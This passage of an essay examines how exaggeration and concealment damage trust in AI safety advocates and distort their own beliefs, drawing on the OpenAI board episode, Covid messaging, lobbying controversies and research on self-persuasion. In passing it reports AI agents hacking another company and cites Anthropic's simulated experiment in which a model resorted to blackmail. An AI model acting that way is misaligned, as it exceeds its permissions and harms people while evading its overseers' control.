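These facts show a conflict of interest that Toner's critics could reasonably ask about, but they are weak evidence of a plot. In Sutskever's account, the proposal came after the removal, and a group that had planned a merger would presumably have discussed the obstacles beforehand. He had heard only speculation that Anthropic contacted directors that month. Sutskever, who wrote the memo and voted for the removal, opposed the merger. D'Angelo also voted for the removal, and he kept his seat when Altman returned. A merger was also less strange for OpenAI than for an ordinary company,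 because its charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does.

Another remark made the suspicion worse. When executives said that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI and so betray its mission, Toner replied, as Sutskever remembered it, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but he thought it was definitely false that weekend. Toner's point about a nonprofit's duties is defensible, since a charity meant to benefit humanity might have to close a dangerous business. But the people in the room had just asked why the directors were willing to risk everybody's jobs, and she gave them a principle without the facts that might have justified applying it.

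Outsiders also assumed that Altman and the board had fallen out over the danger of AI. Shear wrote on X on Monday that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. He said its reasoning was completely different, but didn't say what it was. His statement is compatible with the directors' later testimony about a loss of trust, but trust mattered partly because of safety, which the directors could have explained in two sentences. McCauley doubted that the board was really overseeing the company at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher".

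### Which secrecy did more damage

The directors got their vote by hiding the plan, but their silence afterward achieved very little. Murati's role came out anyway, and within five days three of the four directors had agreed to give up their seats. The employees' letter complained, among other things, that the directors had not explained the firing, and even Murati and Sutskever ended up wanting Altman back.

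Toner's reputation is another small piece of evidence. Robison (2023) noted that it quickly became unflattering online. The coverage had given the host of The TED AI Show the impression that she was a pessimist about technology, or even a power-seeker using safety as a weapon, until she told him her side.

Nobody can know whether an explanation on Friday would have kept the staff on the directors' side. Toner gives other reasons for the revolt: some staff were about to make a lot of money from a planned sale of shares, many loved their teams, and those who had bad experiences with Altman were afraid to say so. Microsoft's offer also made the threat to leave credible. The secrecy before the vote had weakened any explanation the directors could have given, because an account drawn from Sutskever's memo would have relied on the word of people nobody had questioned, and Altman could have had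 a witness dispute it by that evening.

The directors could have avoided that by citing only what they had seen themselves. Toner's list of examples on the podcast takes about a minute to read aloud. An employee who heard it on the first evening might still have signed the letter, but she could have asked Altman about the safety reviews first.

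## What happens to trust when advocates are found out

The directors who removed Altman lost the staff's support within five days, but an advocate who misleads a legislator may need his help for years. If he learns that she inflated an estimate, he will probably reconsider everything else she told him, including the claims he can't check. Her opponents also gain a damaging story about her that is true.

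How far his distrust spreads to her colleagues depends on whether he thinks her group tolerates deception. Suppose he starts out 80% sure that the group is strict, with only 5% of its members willing to mislead him, and sees a 20% chance that it is lax, with half of them willing. He should then expect about 14% of the members to mislead him. Once he catches the adviser, the chance that the group is lax rises to about 71%, and the chance that the next member he meets would mislead him rises to about 37%. That person may have done nothing wrong, so allies bear much of the loss when a lie comes out.

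The calculation assumes that he checked one adviser at random. If an opponent had searched through a hundred advisers and shown him the worst, he should hardly change his mind, because even a strict group of that size would almost certainly include someone who misleads people. But he seldom knows how many people the opponent looked at.

### Masks and herd immunity

Public health officials went through something similar during the Covid pandemic. On February 29, 2020, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks didn't protect the general public and that health workers needed them. On March 8, Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, told *60 Minutes*, "There's no reason to be walking around with a mask." He said a mask might block a droplet but gave less protection than people thought, and that a rush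 to buy masks could cause a shortage for those who needed them. On April 3 the government began recommending cloth face coverings.

In June, Fauci told the financial news site TheStreet that officials had been worried about the supply of masks. Many people took this as an admission that he had lied in March, but he had apparently believed what he said then. He had mentioned the shortage at the time, and in a private email from February 2020, which journalists obtained the following year, he told a former health secretary that drugstore masks were not really effective at keeping out the virus. He also explained that scientists had since learned how often people without symptoms spread the disease.

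But officials had given two reasons at once, that masks didn't help and that hospitals needed them, and the second made the first look like a pretext. If they had said only that hospitals needed the masks more, they would have had much less to take back.

Fauci's remarks about herd immunity are harder to defend. Herd immunity is the point at which so many people are immune that a disease stops spreading. In December 2020 he told *The New York Times* that he had put the threshold at 70 to 75% when polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. When newer surveys showed 60% or more, he said, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit," and raised the figure to 80 or 85%. He said nobody knew the real number and it probably lay between 70 and 90%, but he wasn't going to say 90%. The reporter attributed the change partly to new science.

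Fauci's figures were not lies by the narrow definition, because they fell within the range he thought likely. But he had let opinion polls influence which part of that range he gave the public, which misled people about how uncertain he was and why his estimate had changed. Three days later Senator Marco Rubio wrote that Fauci had lied about masks and was now distorting the vaccination target. Fauci replied on CNN that the figures were estimates. The accusation about masks was weak by itself, but it was easier to believe because Fauci had just described adjusting a number to suit his audience.

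It is hard to say how much trust Fauci lost because of either episode. Polls by KFF, a health policy research organization, found that the share of Republicans who trusted him fell by nearly thirty points between April and September 2020, before the herd immunity interview, while most Democrats went on trusting him. Donald Trump was also criticizing him during those months, so the change of advice on masks can't account for the whole fall.

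### What candor costs

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from the politics around it. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments on representative samples totalling more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine, while others read messages that openly described either its good or bad features.

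People who read about the vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it, but they trusted health authorities more. Vague messages did not increase willingness, and they lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. So an official who hides a drawback may keep acceptance up for now, but one who is only vague about it may lose trust without raising acceptance.

The adviser faces the same choice when the legislator asks whether chatbots help beginners make biological weapons. If she tells him that the best published trial found no significant gain, he may lose interest in her bill. He would probably trust her more the next time she came to him, but that matters little if this is the only vote she will ever need. Petersen and colleagues measured how much openness increases trust. Their participants had not caught anybody deceiving them, so the experiments don't show how much trust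 an advocate might lose by being found out, which could be more than openness gains. They also measured trust straight away, so the experiments don't show how long the increase would last.

Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust less than admitting drawbacks does. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) describes five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read statistics on subjects such as global warming and immigration, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. They noticed the uncertainty but trusted the numbers and their source only slightly less, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range.

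This suggests that the adviser would do better to say "about 20%, and I could defend anything from 10 to 40" than "about 20%, though there is a lot of uncertainty." But her range would be a personal judgment, while the experiments used measured figures. People may react differently when they learn that a probability of extinction was not measured.

### The Washington fellows

AI safety's first big exposure in Washington came in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in government offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. Fellows worked for the three senators leading on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Another fellow,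 in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI.

Much of this was already public. On its website, Horizon named fellows and where they worked, and listed the OpenAI job in the fellow's biography. Open Philanthropy said on its site that fellows would help draft legislation. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such placements, and other organizations do it too.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy were less open about other things. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when Politico asked how much of its current funding came from Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy's spokesman would not give a total. Both organizations said they didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the program would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", while also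 saying that it valued ideological diversity. The wording about shared interests was missing from Horizon's later page. Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, had also emailed a proposal for licensing AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups founded by eBay's Pierre Omidyar. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he asked because the proposal wasn't final.

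The critics had different interests. Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, computer scientists who study the harms of existing AI systems, feared that talk of extinction would use up Congress's limited attention. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, had no evident stake in which AI risks Congress focused on. He thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy and the AI companies.

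Other outlets made the story sound worse. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The word "covertly" fits Alstott's email better than a list of fellows on a website. The Daily Caller News Foundation called Open Philanthropy left-wing. Politico's follow-up that December, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, described a "small army" of effective altruists and reported that some observers thought the movement had turned into a cult.

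The exposure did not stop Horizon's program. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported in November 2025 that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. By the end of 2025, Horizon claimed to have helped more than 150 people move into technology policy, in a review quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Horizon might have grown faster without the story, but there is no sign that legislators sent its fellows away.

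Habryka and OliviaJ were both glad that Politico had published, though OliviaJ wished people had disclosed the connections themselves first. She thought the exposure had so far done very little to block anyone's work, and hoped this would persuade policy staff who were hiding their ties to be more open.

### Paid videos and unnamed donors

In April 2026 the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported how much safety groups were spending to reach the public through popular video makers. It described the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program that required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, such as lost jobs or catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit, had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew about 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026,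 while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show *SciShow* drew 1.8 million.

Little of this was secret. The institute printed its budget on its application form, ControlAI's founder discussed the payments, and the article does not accuse any creator of hiding a sponsor. Viewers might still not know that the person on screen had a quota, or might assume the presenter agreed with the sponsor. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, told the reporter that he takes several views seriously but leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

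Video titles may be a bigger risk to trust than sponsors' payments. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment. It flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found in the company's paper, and then it reached 10 million views. A viewer who later learns that the experiment was a simulation with invented people may feel cheated by that title.

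Super PACs with money from Meta, OpenAI's circle and Trump's allies were already calling the safety groups "doomers" who obstruct American progress, but their own side was buying videos too. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* recounts how a marketing agency working for Build American AI, the super PAC's sister nonprofit, offered creators $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. The agency made the offer to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, and she published it in WIRED. When Johnston, who runs an industry watchdog, found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics, Leading the Future blamed a vendor and said it had ended the arrangement.

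Safety groups hid some of their donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network, had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs from donors other than Anthropic that it would not name. Accountability and transparency was the first item on its list of AI policy priorities. Its largest named individual donor said the arrangement "seems pretty standard". That is correct, but an organization that asks companies to be transparent invites people to expect the same of it.

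Irreplaceable, a campaign against AI that began in August 2026, is another example. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reported that the campaign was paying organizers $2,000 a week to prepare student walkouts and did not name its donors. Its connection to the Center for AI Safety was easier to find because the founder of an AI safety fellowship had announced it to other effective altruists.

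The only effect these reports measure is audience size. To find out whether payments damage trust, someone would have to show people the same video with and without a clear account of who paid for it.

### The charge that the movement is bought

David Sacks had been making a broader accusation since 2025. As Roytburg (2025) reported, he blamed the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors. He was accusing philanthropists of funding the fear, rather than companies of frightening people to sell their products.

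The accusation spread quickly after Coxon resigned in September 2026. Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult, all of which surged after the resignation. The accounts that pushed them hardest included the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and the Innovation Council's political arm. Johnston also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, and conceded that safety groups are well funded and deserve skepticism. He chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so he could identify prominent accusers but not the share of all critics who had something to gain.

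The accusers relied largely on public records. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleged a "premeditated effort" behind the July open letter from AI company staff and the response to Coxon's resignation. It traced the leaders of two nonprofits that had supported the letter through past jobs, political donations, an Effective Altruism Forum account and a public list of funders. These ties show that many of the people involved know each other and share donors, but not that anyone planned the sequence of events, which began when OpenAI's agents hacked another company.

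A more specific charge concerned METR, the nonprofit that tests AI companies' models for dangerous abilities. The writer Kevin Bass argued that its funding was a conflict of interest, in a post that drew nearly five million views. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, had invested in Anthropic, and foundations linked to him support METR, which evaluates Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz answered that his foundation holds all the shares and he gets no personal benefit. METR refuses money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

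None of this was new. Moskovitz had told Politico in 2023 that he would put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. The conflict is still worth asking about, because a foundation that can give away more when Anthropic's value rises has an indirect interest in good reviews of Anthropic's models. METR could reduce suspicion by explaining the connection in each evaluation, so that readers don't first hear of it from an accuser.

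Accusers can also be caught exaggerating. In the newsletter post *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, sayerji (2026) accused ControlAI of writing both the British and the American bills to ban superintelligence. According to a correction that November, ControlAI had written the British bill but had only been consulted on Sanders's. TIME had reported both facts in September, and the British sponsor had thanked ControlAI in the House of Commons. The post was still right that neither sponsor's press materials disclosed who had helped with the text.

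Polls suggest that the campaign did not calm the public. Zvi quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week of September as in the whole previous year. Shor also found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Soares, who used to struggle for lawmakers' attention, had about six members of Congress come through one meeting to ask questions. But Shor's figures don't measure trust in the people who warn about AI, which can fall even as fear of AI grows.

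### Habryka's prediction

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), Habryka feared a "McCarthy-esque immune reaction" in the United States and Britain if people in government learned how many officials belonged to one close social group that had hidden its connections. The phrase refers to Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for Communists in the 1950s. Habryka thought concealment would make the reaction worse, because people who couldn't tell who was involved would see paranoia as their only option. He also thought a group caught hiding its ties would find it extremely hard to win back trust.

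By late 2026 the rhetoric was close to what he had described. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Pentagon accounts posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Axios described a White House memo attacking the movement as globalist and sectarian. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, compared effective altruism to Marxism. Trump wrote that people who warn about AI would turn out to be working for others who "do not have the best interests of the United States in mind" (Mother Jones, *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained*, 2026).

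There is less evidence that officials have lost their jobs over such ties. The clearest case is Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher whom the Commerce Department chose in April 2026 to run its center for testing AI models. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) gave the department's explanation, which was that it had decided to move in a different direction while he was still joining.

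The administration had a separate dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for some purposes. About two months before the department replaced Burns, the defense secretary announced that companies doing business with the military could not do business with Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. Burns may have lost the post because of that dispute, regardless of what anyone thought of effective altruism. The layoffs that Fortune (2025) reported were expected at the government's AI Safety Institute are even weaker evidence, because the Trump administration was cutting jobs across many agencies at the time.

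Other evidence counts against a purge. A Horizon recruitment notice carried by Rutgers listed the White House and the Department of War (the Pentagon) among the places that had taken its fellows. The administration's policy also became somewhat more cautious. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order on AI security that a source described to Axios' *AI+ Government* as "just something doomers wanted". On June 2 he signed an order on the subject, which Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw as a turn toward a more custodial approach. In Britain, where Habryka had expected a similar reaction, an MP publicly thanked ControlAI.

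Habryka was therefore partly right about the hostility, but the evidence for his explanation of it is weaker. Politico exposed the fellows in 2023, and the program grew for at least two more years. The fiercest attacks came in September 2026, after Coxon and Hubinger had said openly what they feared and Amodei had called for slower development. Concealed ties gave the accusers material, but the growing chance of regulation seems to have provoked them.

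The movement's leaders have since responded by explaining themselves more. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the scrutiny was a chance to open up because people were curious (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Openness may not protect individuals, though. Burns had worked openly at Anthropic, and the department knew it when it chose him. The next candidate may decide it is safer to play down such a connection, which would give officials a better reason for suspicion than they had with Burns.

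## How strategic messaging distorts advocates' own beliefs

Exaggeration can do damage even if nobody accuses the speaker of it, because it may change what she believes. An adviser who privately puts the chance of extinction at 20% but tells legislators 60% may find after a year that 35% sounds about right. By then she will have heard colleagues repeat her 60%, and the one colleague who used to question her numbers may have left.

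If the advocate came to believe the 60%, she would be harder to correct, because she would no longer be lying and so nobody could catch her by comparing her public and private statements. She would also use the wrong number for her own decisions, such as whether to back a harmful law because it might reduce the risk.

### Debaters and their assigned sides

Self-persuasion means coming to believe a position because one has argued for it. It is hard to detect in working advocates, because most people campaign for things they already believed. If campaigners against AI are more frightened than other people, they may have been frightened before they started campaigning. Debating competitions avoid this problem because the organizers decide at random who argues for which side.

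For *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online. The debaters argued 19 motions, on subjects such as breaking up technology companies. They had fifteen minutes to prepare after learning their side, and couldn't research the topic. Just before the speeches, they privately estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true. One statement, for a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's zone of travel without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. More accurate answers gave debaters a better chance of a cash prize, so favoring their own side was likely to lower that chance.

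At the start of the competitions, the two sides' factual beliefs matched. After fifteen minutes of preparation they were 7 percentage points apart, because each side gave more credence to factual claims that supported its position. Debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, and the gap in those estimates was 6 points. They had not yet made a speech, so preparing the case was enough to shift their beliefs.

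The debaters then spent an hour hearing the other side. In the online competitions, the average number of opposing arguments they could name rose from 2.8 to 3.5. But afterward the factual gap was still 5 points and the confidence gap was 8, and neither had changed by a statistically significant amount. About 80% of the factual effect remained the next day, and the study did not follow the debaters for longer.

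Paying debaters ten times as much for accuracy made no clear difference. The gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points for the less experienced half of debaters and 4 points for the rest, but experience didn't reduce the gap in confidence. The competition judges, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted the effect and slightly overestimated it, so it persists even though people in the debating world know about it.

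The effect was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Both sides seemed to move by similar amounts, which puts each about three or four points from neutral. A shift of that size would take the adviser from 20% to 23% or 24%. But debaters change sides between rounds, so this study can't show whether such shifts add up for someone who argues the same side for years, as she does. Her beliefs may also shift less than a debater's, because she chose her side and already believes most of what she says.

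Schwardmann and colleagues mention people who argue the same side for years. Financial advisers put their own money into the underperforming funds that earn them commissions. Around the financial crisis of 2007–8, mortgage salespeople did worse with their own property than people outside the business. Both groups seem to have believed their own sales pitches, though optimists may also be more likely to take such jobs.

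### Conviction helps to persuade

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others, since a person who believes what she says won't give herself away. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested this by giving 288 people an intelligence test and telling half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing an interviewer they had done well. Before any interview, everyone privately estimated the chance that they were in the top two of their group of four.

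Participants who expected to persuade someone put their chance of being in the top two at 62.0% on average, against 57.8% for the others. Only half the participants could be in the top two, so both groups were overconfident. The difference between the groups loses statistical significance if one participant, who estimated 5%, is excluded. But a follow-up with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%.

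The main experiment also tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. Participants got feedback that was sometimes wrong by chance, which made some of them more confident than others who had done equally well. For each extra percentage point of private confidence, interviewers rated a person's chance of being in the top two about 0.3 points higher. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people who expected to persuade others became overconfident and looked for information in ways likely to bring them good news. The rise in confidence was small, about two-thirds of a correct answer on a scale of 31.

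An advocate who has persuaded herself of a 60% estimate may therefore convince more people than one who states it without believing it. Donors and television producers who prefer convincing speakers will reward the one whose judgment has shifted, though neither she nor they intend this. Competition judges also gave slightly higher marks to debaters whose beliefs already matched their side, but the evidence for this was weak.

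### Reading for ammunition

People also misjudge evidence when they know in advance which side they will be on. In a series of experiments, pairs of students played the plaintiff and the defendant in a $100,000 dispute over a road accident. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony. Before trying to agree on a settlement, each privately guessed what a real judge had awarded based on the same file. The plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'.

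In one version, published in 1995, some students learned their role only after reading the file. Those who knew their role beforehand were more likely to fail to settle. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information, so a student who knows she is the plaintiff will weigh the file as a plaintiff would. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and got largely similar results, though Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the average effect was about half as large.

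Professionals do something similar. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (1996), Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein studied contract negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. When asked which other districts were comparable, the unions named better-paying ones than the boards did. Strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. The biased lists may not have caused the strikes, since relations may have been worse in those districts for other reasons.

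None of these experiments involved AI safety advocates, but similar effects seem likely among them. Someone whose job is to argue that AI is dangerous will probably read each new study looking for something to put in a briefing. If a study has one alarming result and two reassuring ones, she will remember the alarming one, and she may not notice that a colleague with no briefing to write would read the study differently. A lobbyist who has to reassure legislators will tend to remember the reassuring results instead.

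### A group that quotes itself

Exaggeration can also distort the evidence that members of a group get from each other. Suppose that everyone in a group privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% but says 20% in public. Each member respects the others, so she averages their public figure with her own belief and arrives at 15%. If they all keep doubling their beliefs in public and averaging in this way, they next say 30% and believe 22.5%, then say 45% and believe about 34%, without having learned anything about AI.

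If members publicly state *k* times the probability they privately believe, then average the two figures to form a new belief, each round multiplies their belief by (1 + *k*)/2. With doubling, the multiplier is 1.5, so a belief that starts at 10% reaches 51% after four rounds. The process then has to stop, because members would have to claim 101%.

Understatement has the opposite effect. If all members state half the probability they believe (*k* = 0.5), each round multiplies the group's belief by 0.75, so a belief that starts at 10% falls to 7.5%, then 5.6%, then 4.2%. Policy staff who keep sounding calm to officials could therefore become less concerned themselves, just as a protest group could become more alarmed by exaggerating. After three rounds, one group's belief would be eight times the other's, even though both started with the same belief and the same evidence, and each would probably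 suspect the other of dishonesty.

Members could prevent this by correcting for the exaggeration. If each knows that the others are doubling, she can halve what they say and get back to 10%. But people may underestimate how much their friends exaggerate. If they think the others inflate by half when they in fact double, three rounds still take them from 10% to about 16%. The debaters give some reason to expect that people will correct too little. During preparation they thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and that imbalance explained 44% of their increased confidence, which suggests that they didn't fully allow for having looked harder on one side.

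These numbers are invented, and real groups don't update in rounds. Their members also share reasons, and someone who asks for the reasoning behind a 45% estimate may find none. But sharing only selected facts can mislead a group even when they are all true. Suppose ten researchers each find one alarming result and one reassuring one, and each tells the others only about the alarming one. Each researcher now knows of ten alarming results and one reassuring one, although the group found ten of each. They can't correct for this without guessing what the others left out.

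A lie also makes a group worse at handling new evidence. If a colleague brings the adviser a study suggesting that even 20% is too high, she has to find fault with it to defend her 60%, and the people who trust her may learn to dismiss it too. Yudkowsky has argued that people who defend a falsehood end up attacking the rules of reasoning that would expose it. The adviser might say, for example, that only people who want delay ask for sources. Her colleagues would then have a bad rule for judging evidence, even on subjects she hasn't lied about.

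### Who leaves and who joins

A group's beliefs can shift through turnover even if no individual changes her mind. Suppose half of an organization's 100 staff object when a claim goes beyond the evidence. Each year 30% of the objectors resign because they are tired of arguing, and the organization replaces them with people who like its message. After three years about 17 objectors remain. If three randomly chosen staff check each press release, the chance that at least one would object to an exaggeration falls from about 88% to 43%. Objectors who stay but no longer speak up have the same effect on the press release as those who leave.

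Managers may unintentionally hire for agreement. If they choose the people who give the most stirring answers about why AI is dangerous, they will get staff who agree with the message, and they may take that agreement as a sign that the message is true.

Habryka thinks a community that spent most of its time on political advocacy would quickly lose its sanity. He expects advocates to be tempted to exaggerate or lie for the sake of power, which would drive away people of high integrity and blur the meaning of terms such as "alignment", for the advocates as well as the public. He advises young people who have just become interested in humanity's future not to spend their first few years persuading others, because he considers that a terrible environment for thinking honestly about the ideas.

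Someone asked Habryka why the movement couldn't give up a little integrity now and recover it once the danger had passed. He answered with a story in which Gandhi is offered money to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to commit murder. After the first pill, Gandhi objects a little less to the second. Habryka thinks that people who have lost some of their ability to think clearly likewise care less about losing more. He added that somebody still has to work out how to make AI safe, and that even clever people easily fool themselves about that problem.

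Another participant in a later discussion told Habryka that he was underrating self-deception, arguing that some people plan to mislead others, but more notice that a claim is useful and then stop questioning it. Habryka agreed that this happens a lot, but he thinks it is more common outside the AI safety community, and that the community stands out for having people who deliberately plan what others should believe. Both were relying on their own experience. Nobody in the exchange had counted how many people left an organization over its messaging, or compared new recruits with the people they replaced.

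### Keeping advocacy apart from judgment

Lawyers argue for positions they may not hold, and many seem to know when a client's case is weak. An experienced AI safety advocate might likewise keep her private estimate separate from her public case. The debating results are mixed evidence for this, since experience more than halved the factual gap, but experienced debaters were just as overconfident about their side as novices.

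Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (*Creating Convergence*, 1997) report that seasoned contract negotiators and experienced trial attorneys may have self-serving biases too. They doubt that experience removes the bias, because a lawyer who gets a worse judgment than she expected can blame an unfair judge. An AI advocate has even less chance to learn from experience, because she may never find out whether she was right. If no catastrophe happens in the next decade, she can say that it's still coming or that her warnings prevented it. She can also spend months among people who agree with her, whereas a lawyer faces an opponent in every case.

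An organization could instead separate research from advocacy, so that the people who estimate the risk never write press releases. That should protect the estimate as long as the advocates can't influence the researchers' pay or choose what they publish. The separation may be hard to maintain, though. *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents* (Ashenfelter and Dahl, 2005) studies disputes in which an arbitrator has to choose one side's final offer. Its data suggest that expert agents may at first have moderated the parties' biases. Over time, nearly everyone hired such agents and used them mainly to sway the decision. A research team whose parent organization also runs campaigns could end up being used the same way, with campaigners citing its reports only when they help.

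Avoiding advocacy doesn't guarantee good judgment either. The LessWrong moderator who promoted Habryka and OliviaJ's conversation thought that the site's readers instinctively disliked advocacy, and that much of this dislike was a bias. A researcher who never states her estimate in public doesn't hear what critics would say about it. Habryka complains about people who stop working on AI safety and find reasons to work on making AI more powerful instead, a mistake people can make without doing any advocacy.

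Public argument can also correct some beliefs. Debaters' political leanings accounted for a 4.6-point gap in their factual beliefs before the debates and a 1.4-point gap afterward. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the gap shrank because many debaters had to argue against their own politics, while the debates kept reinforcing their assigned sides. An advocate who regularly has to argue her opponents' case may therefore judge better than someone who never argues at all.

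### Private forecasts and open dissent

Advocates can't protect their judgment just by knowing about these effects. In an earlier version of the bargaining experiment, the researchers told participants about the bias, but this didn't change their guesses or how often they settled. Participants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were not.

Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. Babcock and colleagues tested this with 98 business students in 49 pairs. In the ordinary condition, the plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses about the judge's award differed by $21,783 on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. When both sides first wrote down the weaknesses in their own case, the average difference fell to $4,676 and only 4% failed to settle. This was a small experiment with students, but the adviser could do the same thing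 in ten minutes before each briefing, writing down the best reasons to think that 20% is too high and the best objections to her bill.

She can also write a private forecast, with a date and her reasons. She should do it before she starts the job, because the debaters' private answers shifted after just fifteen minutes of preparation, and a forecast from her second year may only reflect the job's influence on her views. When she makes a new estimate, she can list what she has learned since the last one. If her estimate has risen from 20% to 35% and the list is mostly other advocates' figures, her own side has probably persuaded her.

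Colleagues can break the averaging loop by sharing the estimates they privately hold instead of the ones they state publicly. If the group in the example had written their estimates on unsigned slips before discussing them, everyone would have seen 10%, and the average would have stayed there. This depends on people writing what they think, which is easier when nobody can trace the slip, so the group needs to be large enough that one unusual answer doesn't identify its author.

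Someone who works on explaining AI risk to the public and policymakers described another habit in the discussion with Habryka. Almost every day, this person takes an argument against AI and asks whether the same argument about social media would have persuaded them that social media had to be shut down. If not, people may be accepting the argument only because they like its conclusion. Their organization tests its explanations on volunteers to find out what confuses people, and it tries to be frank about its uncertainties. An organization can therefore work hard on its message without giving a more frightening number than the one it believes.

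Keeping objectors is harder than writing forecasts and depends more on managers. Managers can let staff disagree with the organization in public, publish a dissenting note beside a report, and ask people who resign whether they had stopped believing the message. Pressure groups usually keep disagreement private, because opponents will quote any they find. Opponents could also quote the adviser's list of weaknesses, so if she expects a leak, she will be tempted to leave out the worst ones. She has less to fear from a leak if she has already told the legislator about them.
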